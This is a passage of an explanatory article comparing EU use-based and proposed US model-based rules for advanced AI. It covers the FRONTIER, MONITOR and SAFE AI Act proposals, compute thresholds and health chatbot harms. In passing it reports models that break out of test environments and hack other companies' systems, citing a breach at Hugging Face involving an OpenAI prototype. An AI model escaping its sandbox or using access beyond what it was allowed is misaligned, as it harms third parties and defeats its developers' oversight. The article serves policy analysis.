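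But the device rules might not cover even those letters. A supplier could describe the tool as office software that saves doctors typing, even though a wrong dose in a letter could kill a patient. A regulator would decide whether to accept that description based on how much the tool did with the patient's data, and only partly on how dangerous its mistakes were.

### What the American bills would regulate

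The US Congress has three main proposals for advanced AI, and none is law. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations and the government could block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. The proposals attach their duties mainly to models and developers:

| Proposal | What brings it into play | Main duties |
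|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The computing power used to train a model, and the developer's revenue and spending | Developers publish and follow a safety framework, with outside checks but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | An advanced model | The developer needs approval before release, and independent organisations verify the model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | An advanced model, including one used only inside the company | Government evaluators test it against government standards, and developers are liable for some unintended actions |

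The approval required by the MONITOR Act is most like an aircraft type certificate, because the developer has to get it before release. But a type certificate specifies the aircraft's category and operating limits, and a licence for a general-purpose model would need something similar to be much use to a hospital. Otherwise, customers might mistake permission to release the model for a finding that it is safe in their product.

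The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a framework and hire an auditor to check every year that the developer follows it. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also needs an assessment by a licensed organisation. These details may change, because Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service.

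Under the July bill's test for tolerable risk, a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The engineers usually set a limit on risk instead. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year. If the model is expected to save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, its safeguards could pass the bill's test. Yet its chance of causing a disaster would be 10,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case.

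The bill starts with the model, but applying its test also requires information about how people will use the model. An assessor cannot estimate the lives saved by medical research without predicting how many researchers will use the model and what they will do with it.

The bill also considers use in two smaller ways. Developers must reassess a model after they significantly change how they deploy it, such as by publishing the weights or adding a feature. The bill also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That exclusion could lead to many disputes, because models nearly always work with other software. If an agent transfers money to a criminal, the model, the payment tool and the missing approval step may all have contributed.

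The SAFE AI Act would address the accident at OpenAI most directly. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs defended it by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, so the assessment would not have to wait for a product. However, Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would not begin for 18 months.

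Unlike the rest of the draft, the liability rule doesn't require anyone to list a model's uses in advance. It would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a court can apply it after an accident, when everyone knows what the model was doing and who got hurt. It is less clear whether a wrong dose in a discharge letter would count as the model's "action", since a doctor signed the letter and a pharmacist approved it.

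### Which harms each approach misses

A law based on use can produce a detailed assessment, but a company may avoid it by declaring no use. A law based on the model avoids this problem but gives customers little evidence about their own products. Four cases show the difference:

| Case | Law based on a stated use | Law based on the model or its developer |
|---|---|---|
| An agency uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants | The agency may have to assess it, if it realises that the law applies | The developer assesses severe risks, but probably not bias in this agency's rankings |
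| A patient asks a general chatbot about chest pain | The rules may not apply if the maker disclaims medical use | The developer may not have to consider ordinary medical errors |
| A developer tests a model it will never sell | There may be no product to regulate | The SAFE AI Act would cover it, but the EU's rules might not |
| A criminal adapts a small open model for fraud | The criminal ignores the rules | The model may fall below the computing threshold |

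The EU's position on the third case is uncertain because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release. A developer that sells a model with systemic risk must also consider risks from the model's development. But OpenAI never intended to release the prototype involved in the breach at Hugging Face, so a company in its position could argue that the Act did not apply to that model.

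Fine-tuning can leave another gap. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that adapts somebody else's model generally takes on the developer's duties for the changed model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most companies use far less. If such a company weakened a model's refusals while training it to write advertisements, it might have neither the duties for models nor those for high-risk uses.

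Computing thresholds also need regular revision. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Raising it would exempt developers whose models had become ordinary. But if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with half as much computing, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

The harms most likely to escape both approaches are small ones that happen often. Suppose a general chatbot answers 10 million health questions a day, and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury. That would be ten injuries a day, or 3,650 a year. The July bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so these injuries would never qualify. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such condition and mentions public health, so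 it might cover them. But they don't fit any of the four risks that the Code of Practice always requires developers to assess, and a developer might not add them to its assessment.

ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. It noted that general chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for health care. Doctors and patients use them for it anyway, so a rule that depends on how the maker describes the product leaves out a use the maker can easily foresee.

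Lawmakers could base the duty on actual use instead. A company that runs a popular chatbot can estimate from its own records how many people ask about medicines. Once that number passed a set level, the law could require the company to assess medical advice as a defined use, whatever its terms of service said. The company would have to pay for the testing, and its users would lose some privacy. The rule might also tempt the company to refuse all health questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask. It would not work for models that people run on their own computers, because the developer has no such records.

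The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable uses as well as the maker's stated purpose. An injured patient might therefore have a claim against the maker of a chatbot even if the chatbot was never a medical device. The patient would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the injury, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.
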